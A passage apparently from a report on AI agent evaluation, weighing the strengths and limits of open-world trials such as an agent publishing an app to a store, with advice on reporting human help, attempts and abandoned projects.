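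An open-world evaluation can also reveal an ability before anyone has built a benchmark for it. If an agent publishes a working app without help, readers learn that the system can do this. The transcript may also show unexpected difficulties, such as failing to complete an identity check after writing excellent code.

But a single attempt is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. With 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%. Repeating the attempt may be difficult or impossible, since the account now exists and the store's reviewers have already seen the app. Another agent trying a month later may face different reviewers and rules.

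Human help also makes results harder to compare. When an agent reaches an identity check, one evaluator might have staff complete it so that the later steps can be tested, while another might record a failure. Both decisions are reasonable, but the results would differ even if the agents behaved identically.

Open-world evaluations also depend on judgement to select and describe the tasks. A company could try several ambitious projects and publicise only the one that succeeded. Critics can therefore argue that these evaluations make it too easy to replace measurement with impressive stories.

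Supporters can reply that these tests answer a different question, and that most reporting standards still apply. An open-world report can include the model, scaffold, cost, time, number of attempts and transcript. It also needs a list of every time a person helped the agent, and it should mention abandoned projects. Readers could use the report to judge what the agent achieved and how much of the work it did itself, but not to rank two agents a few points apart.

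The International Network's guide covers neither agent evaluations nor open-world evaluations, but it recommends combining different kinds of test. An evaluator could use an open-world trial to discover where agents fail, then build repeatable tasks around those failures. After the app-store trial, for instance, evaluators could build a copy of the submission process and test agents on 100 ways a reviewer might reject an app. They could compare agents on these tasks under matching conditions and report error bars. They would still need occasional trials with a real store, because the copy would include only the kinds of rejection its builders had thought of.
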